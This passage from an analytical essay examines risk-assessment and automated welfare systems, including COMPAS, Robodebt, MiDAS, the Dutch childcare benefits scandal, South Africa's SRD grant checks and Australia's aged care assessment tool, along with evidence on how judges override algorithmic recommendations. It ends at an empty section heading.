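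ProPublica's data also contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) corrects it, which lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap remains. But it makes COMPAS's higher-risk labels look less reliable, because with the same error rates and a lower reoffending rate, about 52% of them would prove right instead of 61%.

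COMPAS was only modestly accurate. In ProPublica's analysis, it correctly ranked which of two randomly chosen defendants was the greater risk about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Only 20% of its forecasts of violent crime were right. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* (2023) describes how experts lost faith in psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness in the 1970s and 1980s because so many of the people they called dangerous were not. Structured tools may predict better than those psychiatrists did but still produce too many false positives to justify a longer sentence.

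### Laypeople against COMPAS

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than untrained people. They recruited 400 people online and gave each one short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, covering sex, age, current charge and previous offences but not race. The participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. On average, they were right 62% of the time. The majority view of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right for 65% of the same defendants.

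Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. This raises doubts about the value of Northpointe's more complicated method, which, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, derives scores from 137 questions using calculations the company keeps secret. The finding is less of a problem for defenders of formulas in general, since Dawes had argued decades earlier that a simple sum of a few relevant facts often does as well as a more elaborate formula.

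Zhiyuan Lin and three colleagues challenged the comparison with laypeople in 2020. They repeated the experiment under the original conditions and got nearly the same result. But participants in the original experiment learned after each answer whether they had been right, which a judge seldom does. When Lin's team removed this feedback, people did worse and the gap between them and the algorithms widened. Algorithms also beat people in the three other datasets the team tried, and when both were given more facts.

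The original result therefore shows that COMPAS adds little to a few obvious facts, but it doesn't show that judges in court would match COMPAS. Dressel and Farid made the task unusually easy by choosing the facts for participants and correcting their mistakes as they went. Neither experiment tested judges, who see the defendant, hear from lawyers and have years of experience. Grove and Meehl's evidence gives little reason to expect that experience or a personal impression would help much, but we can't infer judges' accuracy from laypeople's scores.

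### *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS at sentencing in the case of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The authorities linked the car to a shooting, but Loomis denied taking part in it. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula, that the score described a group and not him, and that the tool should not have used his sex as a factor.

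The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that Loomis could check the answers that went into his score, though he could not see how COMPAS weighted them. It accepted the use of sex because this made the tool more accurate. ProPublica's figures give that some support, since they suggest that ignoring sex overstates women's risk relative to men's. In Broward County, which did not use COMPAS's separate test for women, 48% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61% of men with the same rating.

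But the court limited how judges could use a score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. The judge may use it to help decide whether a low-risk offender could avoid prison, whether someone can safely live under supervision, and what conditions to set. Presentence reports that include COMPAS scores must also include a warning that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that some studies have raised concerns about racial bias, and that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin.

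Green objects that a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence. The list of permitted uses partly answers this objection, since a low score could keep someone out of prison without a high score ever lengthening a sentence. But this distinction is hard to maintain in practice. If two people face prison for the same offence and only the one with a low score gets probation, the other is in prison partly because of his score, even if the judge gives other reasons.

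A judge who is warned that a score may be biased against minorities still doesn't know whether to adjust it for the defendant in front of her, or by how much. The court let judges use COMPAS with a warning that it had not been validated locally, although it could have asked the state to validate it first.

### A local check in Oregon

Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, recently did this kind of validation for the PSA. *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) covers a sample of 7,077 people whose cases opened and closed between June 2023 and December 2025. The share who missed court rose from 14.5% in the lowest risk group to 43% in the highest, and the share arrested again rose from 7.5% to 32%. This pattern is much clearer than the one Danser and colleagues found in Dane County.

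The PSA was still only moderately good at telling individuals apart. Given one person who missed court and one who did not, it ranked them correctly 63% of the time. The figure was 66% for new arrests. Both figures fell to 59% for people charged with felonies, who face the most serious consequences. Lovins and Magnuson describe the overall results as "acceptable" and recommend that the county keep using the tool. Northpointe, however, classed anything between 60% and 70% as low to moderate in its guidance. The county also uses the PSA to decide how closely to monitor people after release. If monitoring works, it will have prevented some misconduct by people with high scores and made the PSA look less accurate than it is.

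In Multnomah, a high score leads at most to weekly telephone calls and perhaps a monthly meeting. Judges there do not use the scores to decide whom to detain, so a false positive harms the defendant far less than it would at a bail hearing. A tool with this level of accuracy is much easier to defend for assigning calls and meetings than for keeping someone in jail.

The flag for violent crime performed worst. About 10% of people with the flag were arrested for a new violent offence, compared with 6% of those without it, and the flag predicted these arrests barely better than chance. The county had suspected this and had already left the flag off the reports that judges see. Withholding the flag protects defendants better than the Wisconsin court's approach of showing judges a score with a warning. The flag's poor performance also casts doubt on the rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues derived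 in Dane County, under which a judge would see the PSA only when that same flag was raised.

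## What went wrong in automated welfare

In most of the welfare systems that have done serious harm, software applied a rule to records the state already held to determine whether someone owed money, had committed fraud or was too well off to need help. Unlike a bail score, which forecasts what a defendant will do, these systems made no forecast. The research that favours formulas does little to justify them, because it concerns formulas that researchers had tested against real outcomes.

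An official with the power to override the decision might not have prevented the harm. That depends on whether the fault lay in the law, the data, the rule, a prediction or the appeal, because an official reviewing a single file can correct only some of these faults.

### Robodebt

Australia adjusts many benefits to a person's income in each fortnight, but its tax records cover longer periods. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used averages from these records to estimate fortnightly income, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Beach (2026) describes the process in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The department took a person's income from the tax office, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income she had reported while on benefits. If the figures didn't match, she had to explain why. If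 she didn't send enough information, the department treated the apparent overpayment as a debt.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then leaves her job to study. Her income for the July-to-June financial year is $26,000. From January she claims a student benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200. (The real rates were different, but the method was the same.) She truthfully reports earning nothing. Averaging divides her $26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year.

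| January to June | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $100 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $400 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

Her income figure and the tax office's were both correct. The debt came entirely from assuming that she earned the same amount all year. Deanna Amato had a very similar history of six months' work followed by study. Her test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful. Austaxpolicy quotes her evidence that it was "really obvious" what the department had done.

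Averaging can also miss real overpayments, so it was a bad method even for a department that cared only about recovering money. Suppose someone on the same benefit earns $400 every second fortnight, all year, and reports none of it. She owes $100 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $1,300. But her income averages $200 a fortnight, so averaging shows no debt.

Income averaging was also least reliable for people with uneven incomes from part-time and casual work, which the government wanted claimants to take. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, notes in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage such work. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, and remembers thinking that the department couldn't possibly have done it.

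A mismatch between tax records and reported income, like a fraud score, was a good reason to question someone but not enough to establish a debt. Some people replied with details that allowed the department to calculate a debt properly, and the compensation scheme pays them nothing. The department acted unlawfully when it treated average income as proof of a debt because no better information had arrived.

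Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. People went without food and fell deep into debt, and some died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

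A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Beach quotes its account of how the plan got through government. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which was based on a person's actual fortnightly income. In a February 2015 briefing, ministers were told that the scheme would, or might, need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed that officials should develop the idea and any necessary change in the law. But the proposal drafted for Cabinet by early March said that no new law was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The government expected the package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years.

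According to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government persisted with it for almost three more years. Claimants later alleged in a lawsuit that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The lawsuit settled before any court decided whether that was true.

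A caseworker could have stopped almost any of these debts by asking an employer for payslips, but the scheme left that to the claimant. A caseworker who only checked the computer's arithmetic would have approved the $5,200, because $26,000 divided by 26 is $1,000. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions and had more authority than a caseworker, did find the mistake and repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the department kept using the method on everyone else. Beach thinks the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017.

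In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million, on top of the $112 million settlement from 2021. About 125,000 people will share the $475 million set aside for compensation. Someone who repaid a debt based wholly on averaging can accept $1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. People who became mentally ill after someone close to them died can also claim if a false debt contributed to the death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the scheme expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the savings it had hoped for.

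### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake two years before Australia. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a system that looked for claimants who had hidden earnings. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who lost her job halfway through a quarter then appeared to have been working while she claimed benefits.

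MiDAS sent claimants a short questionnaire, often through online accounts they no longer used. If a claimant didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest, and the state took it from people's wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. The computer had made 40,195 of them without staff involvement, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong.

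Cases with human involvement had far fewer mistakes, although the cases that reached staff may have been different from the start. But an error rate of 44% is still very high for accusations of fraud, and it shows that human review can give little protection when staff start with a case the computer has already flagged. Fraud requires deliberate deception, and neither an average nor an unanswered questionnaire is evidence of that. An official required to record evidence of intent would often have had none. The agency stopped using the computer alone to determine fraud in 2015, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

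### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being incorrect, and staff examined those with the highest scores. A nationality other than Dutch raised an applicant's score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff received no explanation of why a family had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

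The model influenced which families officials investigated, but the tax authority's interpretation of the law determined how much those families had to repay. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs. Under that interpretation, a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share was entitled to no benefit for the year. If a family had received €10,000 and could document all but €200 of its own contribution, it had to return the whole €10,000. The authority also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, often because of small gaps in their paperwork, and then refused them an affordable repayment plan.

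The Dutch government has since recognized around 40,000 parents as victims. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

This scandal suggests that a human decision is not a sufficient safeguard. Officials examined the files and demanded the money, and parents could take the authority to court. But until October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law. A careful reviewer could have cleared a family that had drawn attention because of its nationality if its papers were in order, but would have followed the courts and confirmed the debt if €200 of receipts were missing.

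### South Africa's R370 grant

About 8 million South Africans receive the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month to adults who cannot support themselves. Applicants must have no more than R624 a month in income or financial support. The social security agency, SASSA, checks this by computer. It searches government databases for signs of a job, student funding or other support, and asks the applicant's bank how much money came in that month.

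The bank check counted any deposit as income. If a woman sent her unemployed brother R700 to buy shoes for her children, he was over the limit for that month, even if he spent all of it on the shoes. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held that this misread the rules. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular help that a person has a legal right to receive. Occasional gifts therefore do not count as either.

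Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable, because they still listed people who had left a job or a course. The government had argued that applicants should keep the records up to date. Judge Twala called this absurd, since the databases belong to the government. He declared both the database check and the bank check unconstitutional. He also struck down the rule that people could apply only online, since many of the people the grant is meant for have no smartphone or internet access.

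Applicants could appeal, but the rules barred them from submitting new evidence, so the brother could not send in the receipt for the shoes. An appeal body that applies the same rule to the same record will reach the same answer, however conscientious its members are. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges* that campaigners told the court that 99% of appeals failed and that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time. Because new evidence was barred, the 99% failure rate is no sign that the original decisions were right. Without that bar, it might have meant only that people with hopeless cases were appealing.

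The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for a grant of this size, and argued that without it money would go to people who did not need it. Twala agreed that the risk of abuse was huge. But the government estimated that more than 18.3 million people qualified and had budgeted for 10.5 million, so he concluded that it was using the checks to limit the number of recipients. If he was right, the errors were useful to the government, and it had little reason to look for them.

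A human reviewer who could ask what a deposit was for would have caught the mistake about the shoe money, but there would never have been enough reviewers to check every refusal. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and 8.3 million were approved, so 5.7 million were refused. At ten minutes each, reviewing those refusals would take about 950,000 hours, or a month's work for nearly 6,000 officials. Correcting the definition of income would help everyone with the same problem at once.

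The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that widening the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges asked whether the online system was unfair to people without phones or digital skills (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The court had not ruled by 25 November, when the department responsible told Parliament that it could not finish its plan for a permanent basic income grant until the judgment (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

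### The aged care tool that staff cannot overrule

Since November 2025, assessors in Australia's aged care system have not been allowed to change the computer's result, even if they think it is clinically wrong. An assessor visits an older person who has asked for government-funded help at home and records her condition in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a level of funding, and another rates how urgently she needs it. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it is not a machine-learning model.

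Grove and Meehl's evidence favours a similar division of labour, in which people observe and a formula combines their observations. An important difference is that their formulas had a track record, whereas Aged Care Insite reports that no studies show how well the tool's assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them.

The same article objects that the tool combines 11 validated questionnaires and that their errors compound. The errors may compound if a mistake on one questionnaire can push a person below a cut-off regardless of her other answers. But when a rule adds up several imperfect measures, their errors partly cancel, which is one reason simple sums do so well. The more serious complaint is that nobody has tested whether the 11 together are better or worse than an experienced assessor.

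Assessors could previously override the result. Aged Care Insite reports that the government removed that power against expert advice, and Aged Care Guide reports that it did so without consulting care providers or consumer groups. A campaigner's petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, cites emails released under freedom of information law and says the department warned Sam Rae, the aged care minister, three days before the launch that assessors would be unable to override results.

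### From complaints to the Senate

The petitioner's partner has a brain tumour and relies on physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was at the third of four funding levels under the old system, but after a reassessment the algorithm assigned the third of eight. The petitioner describes this as a fraction of the earlier support, and the couple could no longer afford the physiotherapy. Because assessors are banned from overriding the algorithm, one who agreed with the couple could not have changed the result. A single case does not show that the algorithm is generally wrong.

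By February 2026 the complaints had reached Parliament. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked Rae whether his reforms were just "robo aged care". According to headlines collected in Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*, Rae insisted in March that complaints were minimal, and assessors said in April that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgment.

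That month the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry. At first it covered the hundreds of complaints but not the algorithm itself, a distinction that critics thought close to absurd, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) made the same objection on behalf of people with motor neurone disease. The critics had a point, because someone who handles complaints one by one may find that staff followed the procedure correctly every time and never ask whether the procedure is any good.

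Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, then introduced a bill in the Senate. According to HelloCare (2026), it would let assessors change a result they judged inaccurate, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to request a reassessment. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

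The campaign's petition cites deaths that the algorithm cannot have caused. The television programme *Four Corners* found that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already qualified for. That year ended in June 2025, four months before the algorithm's results became binding.

The results of requests for review are also hard to interpret. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while 215 people withdrew and 102 requests had no legal standing. The 132 make up 59% of the decisions reviewers ruled on, but amount to fewer than one for every thousand of the more than 200,000 assessments the system completes in a year. Neither figure is the error rate, because people who pursue a review probably have better grounds than most, while many of those who received too little may be too ill or tired to ask for one. The figures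 also don't separate cases in which the assessor recorded something wrongly from those in which the algorithm turned correct answers into the wrong level of funding.

### The department's defence

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing argues that standardization lets it distribute limited money consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument because people whose assessors record the same answers receive the same funding, which reduces arbitrary variation between officials.

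But a fixed rule removes only the noise that arises after the assessor fills in the form. Two assessors can still disagree about how well a man manages his medicines. An assessor who isn't allowed to change the result might also be tempted to change the answers that produce it. She might record a bad day as a typical one to get her client the physiotherapy. The department would then have a false record of his condition and no record of the disagreement. If assessors could openly override the tool, the department could at least count how often they disagreed with it and check whether they were right.

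When money is short, overriding also does more harm than its supporters tend to assume. Suppose a budget of $20 million pays for 1,000 people at an average of $20,000 each. If assessors raise the funding of 100 of them by $10,000 each, the extra cost is $1 million, and 50 other people have to wait. Assessors meet the people whose funding they raise but not the people who wait. Well-judged increases may still be worth it, since someone who loses the ability to walk may need far more care later. But if assessors are mostly raising funding because they have met the person, the department is right to stop them.

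Third, the department argues that it tested the tool. It cites 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that led it to change the funding algorithm. According to Aged Care Guide, however, officials told a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. Both statements can be true. The Ombudsman noted that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. Trialling the questions can show that assessors understand them and answer them in a reasonable time, but not whether the final formula turns the answers into the right amount of care, or what happens when no one can correct it.

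### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026, after an investigation that had gone well beyond individual complaints. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result, and that without more openness the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published details of the funding algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use them to reproduce anyone's result.

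The department had also not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to give people a way to have automated decisions reviewed, explanations in plain language, and public access to the underlying rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. Three years after that inquiry, a different department had built another system without these protections.

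The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to override the tool's result with their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has ordered an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and plans to publish the report in the first half of the year.

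The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct, or estimate how often people received the wrong one. Its finding of unreasonableness therefore concerns how the department ran the system, and is consistent with a tool that is right 95% of the time or only half the time. In either case there should be some way to correct errors, because no tool is always right and the law left assessors unable to fix even a glaring mistake. But if assessors may override the tool whenever they disagree, and it is more accurate than they are in ordinary cases, care will become less accurate and less equal.

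In November a Senate committee went further. Its interim report called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm, and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The scoring may have made delays worse, for instance by placing urgent cases in too low a category, but it did not create them. About 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days, according to ANAO. Letting assessors override the algorithm would not shorten that queue, and might lengthen it if each override took time to justify.

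### Bad judgment or bad policy?

If clerks applying the same rule to the same records by hand would have caused the same harm, the computer's judgment was not the main problem. This is one way to tell a failure of machine judgment from a bad policy that a machine carries out.

| System | If clerks had applied the same rule | What needed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The same false debts | Proof of income in each fortnight |
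| MiDAS | The same false findings of fraud | Evidence of intent before any finding |
| Dutch childcare benefit | The same ruinous repayments, perhaps from different families | The all-or-nothing rule and the use of nationality |
| South African grant | The same wrongful refusals | The meaning of income, the old data and the limits on appeals |
| Aged care tool | Unknown | Unknown until someone tests the results |

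Only the Dutch system made predictions about people, and only those predictions belong with Amsterdam's Smart Check as a failure of machine judgment. Robodebt is not evidence that risk scores predict badly, because nobody needed to predict anything. For the same reason, the fact that formulas usually beat experts doesn't justify a system like Robodebt. The woman's payslips would have shown what she earned from January to June.

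Automation still made these policies more dangerous. Clerks would have worked more slowly, so fewer people would have received false debts before the first tribunal rulings. Some clerks would also have noticed that a student with no job was supposedly earning $1,000 a fortnight, and refused to go on or at least asked a supervisor. The Dutch case is a reason not to rely too heavily on clerks to object, because staff and courts there enforced a cruel rule for years.

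Overrides work best against rare mistakes, such as a record that belongs to someone with the same name. When a rule is wrong for everyone whose income is uneven, an override helps only the people whose files reach an official who notices the error, and the remedy is to stop using the rule. In Australia, the tribunal's decisions contained the information needed to do that, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on it.

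The right remedy in the aged care dispute depends on what is wrong with the tool. If its funding levels are right for most people and badly wrong for a few with unusual conditions, a narrow power to override it would prevent much of the harm at a modest cost. If the levels are too low across the board, as Aged Care Insite suggests they may be, each person's care would depend on their assessor's willingness to argue. Parliament would then do better to correct the formula and decide openly how much care it is willing to pay for.

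## What officials do with a machine's advice

The power to override a machine helps only if assessors or judges use it in the right cases. They can overrule the machine when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Official documents on human oversight seldom cite evidence about how people use algorithms, and Green found that those that do focus mostly on the risk that people will rely on algorithms too much. But in the American courts where economists have studied real decisions most closely, judges often overrule their tools, and most judges don't seem to make better decisions as a result. Child-protection workers' overrides look considerably better.

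### Trust before and after a mistake

People who have watched an algorithm make forecasts become less willing to use it, even if they saw it do better than a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their experiments, participants forecast outcomes such as the success of business students, then chose whether to stake a bonus on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

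Abandoning a formula because it sometimes fails leads to more errors when the alternative is less accurate. If a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100 and an official in 70, anyone who watches the formula over those 100 cases will see it fail 20 times. Each failure feels like a reason to go back to the official, even though the official would have failed 30 times.

People do not generally avoid algorithms, however. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Logg and her coauthors complain that other researchers cite the aversion paper as if it measured how often people use algorithms, when it is about the effect of seeing one err. The two findings are compatible, since most of Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. But professional forecasters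 gave its advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Officials who use the same tool every week are professionals and have also seen it fail, so they probably overrule it often.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In June 2011 a new Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and recommended against money bail for anyone with a low or moderate score. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always complied, but it rose by 4. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by early 2016, and that judges faced no oversight in using the scores and no penalty for ignoring them.

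These figures show that the law failed to achieve what legislators wanted, but they don't show that the judges predicted badly, since the judges may have been more cautious than the legislators.

The advice did change some decisions, and for a reason that has little to do with prediction. Kentucky's judges already had access to risk scores before June 2011. The new law added a recommendation, and only for people below the cut-off for high risk. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, therefore compared how bail decisions changed on each side of the cut-off. If a recommendation works only by telling judges something about risk, this one should have had no effect. Instead, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about half. (Release rose by much less, probably because many people who have to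 post money manage to do so and go free anyway.)

Some of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to look at them. In the 2025 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. She puts the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for cases near the cut-off. She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, such as a previous conviction or a missed court date. Judges should be able to tell without software that these people are low-risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 points from 66%.

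Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if the defendant then hurts someone. Her results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which judges learned from a statute what legislators wanted and some of them obeyed. On either account, an agency that adds a recommendation to a score does more than pass on information.

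The recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so if judges had always followed the law's recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial gap in Kentucky seems to come from differences between judges. When Albright allowed for differences in how each judge responded to the law, three-quarters of the gap disappeared. Judges with many Black defendants tended to ignore the recommendation for everyone. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black, the judge's response to the recommendation was 4.1 points smaller. Megan Stevenson, the economist who first studied the Kentucky reform, told The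 Intercept that judges took a moderate score to mean low risk if the defendant was white and higher risk if the defendant was Black. That may have happened in some courtrooms, but making individual judges more even-handed would have closed only a small part of the gap.

### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just above or just below the cut-off for recommending an alternative to prison. The two groups were nearly identical, but those who got the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

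Judges still diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. The Equal Justice Initiative, an American legal charity, reports that some judges said they had no training in using the tool and others said no diversion programmes were available. When officials reject advice because they can't carry it out, their decision doesn't show whether the advice was good.

Judges across the state locked up about as many nonviolent offenders as before. Offenders with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced crime, as it should have if the scores were informative. Over time, judges seemed to use the scores less.

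Age explains part of this. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young defendants high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, the young would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older defendants, and their sentences would have grown by 53%. The actual increases were 4 points and 12%.

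A 19-year-old can be more likely to reoffend than a 40-year-old and also deserve a shorter sentence. The score measures only the risk of reoffending, so a judge who overrules it because of the defendant's youth is not making a mistake about risk. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail young people. If they are right, the New York study described earlier overstated how badly judges predict. The published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), estimates that strict adherence to the score would have increased sentences for young people but reduced incarceration overall.

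Other departures are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to show leniency to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. A later study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia, described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, found a similar disparity among low-risk offenders. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, such as probation, judges disproportionately refused it to Black offenders, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white offenders.

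Yi-Jen Ho, who led that study, also argues that following the tool reduces reoffending. About 14% of people reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation against jail, compared with almost 26% when the judge jailed the person anyway. That comparison can't support his conclusion, because judges chose whom to jail and may have picked the people who worried them most. Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration in Virginia reduced reoffending for up to seven years. If they are right, jail is unlikely to have caused the higher rate, and it seems more likely that the judges noticed a risk the score didn't capture.

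### Sixty-two judges in one city

Officials may overrule a tool because they make a different forecast or because they disagree about what to do given the forecast, and the evidence from Kentucky and Virginia doesn't separate these reasons. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates them using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. The city had built its own points-based tool and checked it on local defendants. The tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overruled 54% of those recommendations, but only 12% of the recommendations to release.

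Suppose a judge releases 830 of 1,000 defendants, and 133 of them fail by missing court or being arrested again. The researchers compare her with the tool at her own release rate by estimating how many would have failed if the 830 defendants with the lowest scores had been released instead. If that number is 113, her choices led to 20 additional failures. A judge who followed the tool's ranking but released more or fewer people than its designers wanted would have the same number of failures as the tool in this comparison.

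Selective labels are a problem here too, but as in New York, the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone below a given score. The researchers used the behaviour of the defendants these judges released to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, the same difference as in the example above. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10% or so who did better than the tool were also fairer by the researchers' measure.

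The percentages depend on that estimate of missing outcomes. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But several ways of making the estimate gave similar answers. Separate analyses of defendants by age and race did too, so a reluctance to jail the young doesn't seem to explain the result here. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, whereas a sentencing judge must also consider blame.

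The 90% figure comes from judges using a fairly good, locally tested tool for a narrow purpose. It doesn't necessarily apply to judges elsewhere, since the city's tool was a better guide than the one in Dane County.

Angelova and colleagues summarize research in other occupations, which has also produced mixed results. Managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse recruits. Doctors who departed from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat mostly had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines about medicines, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

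### Following bad advice

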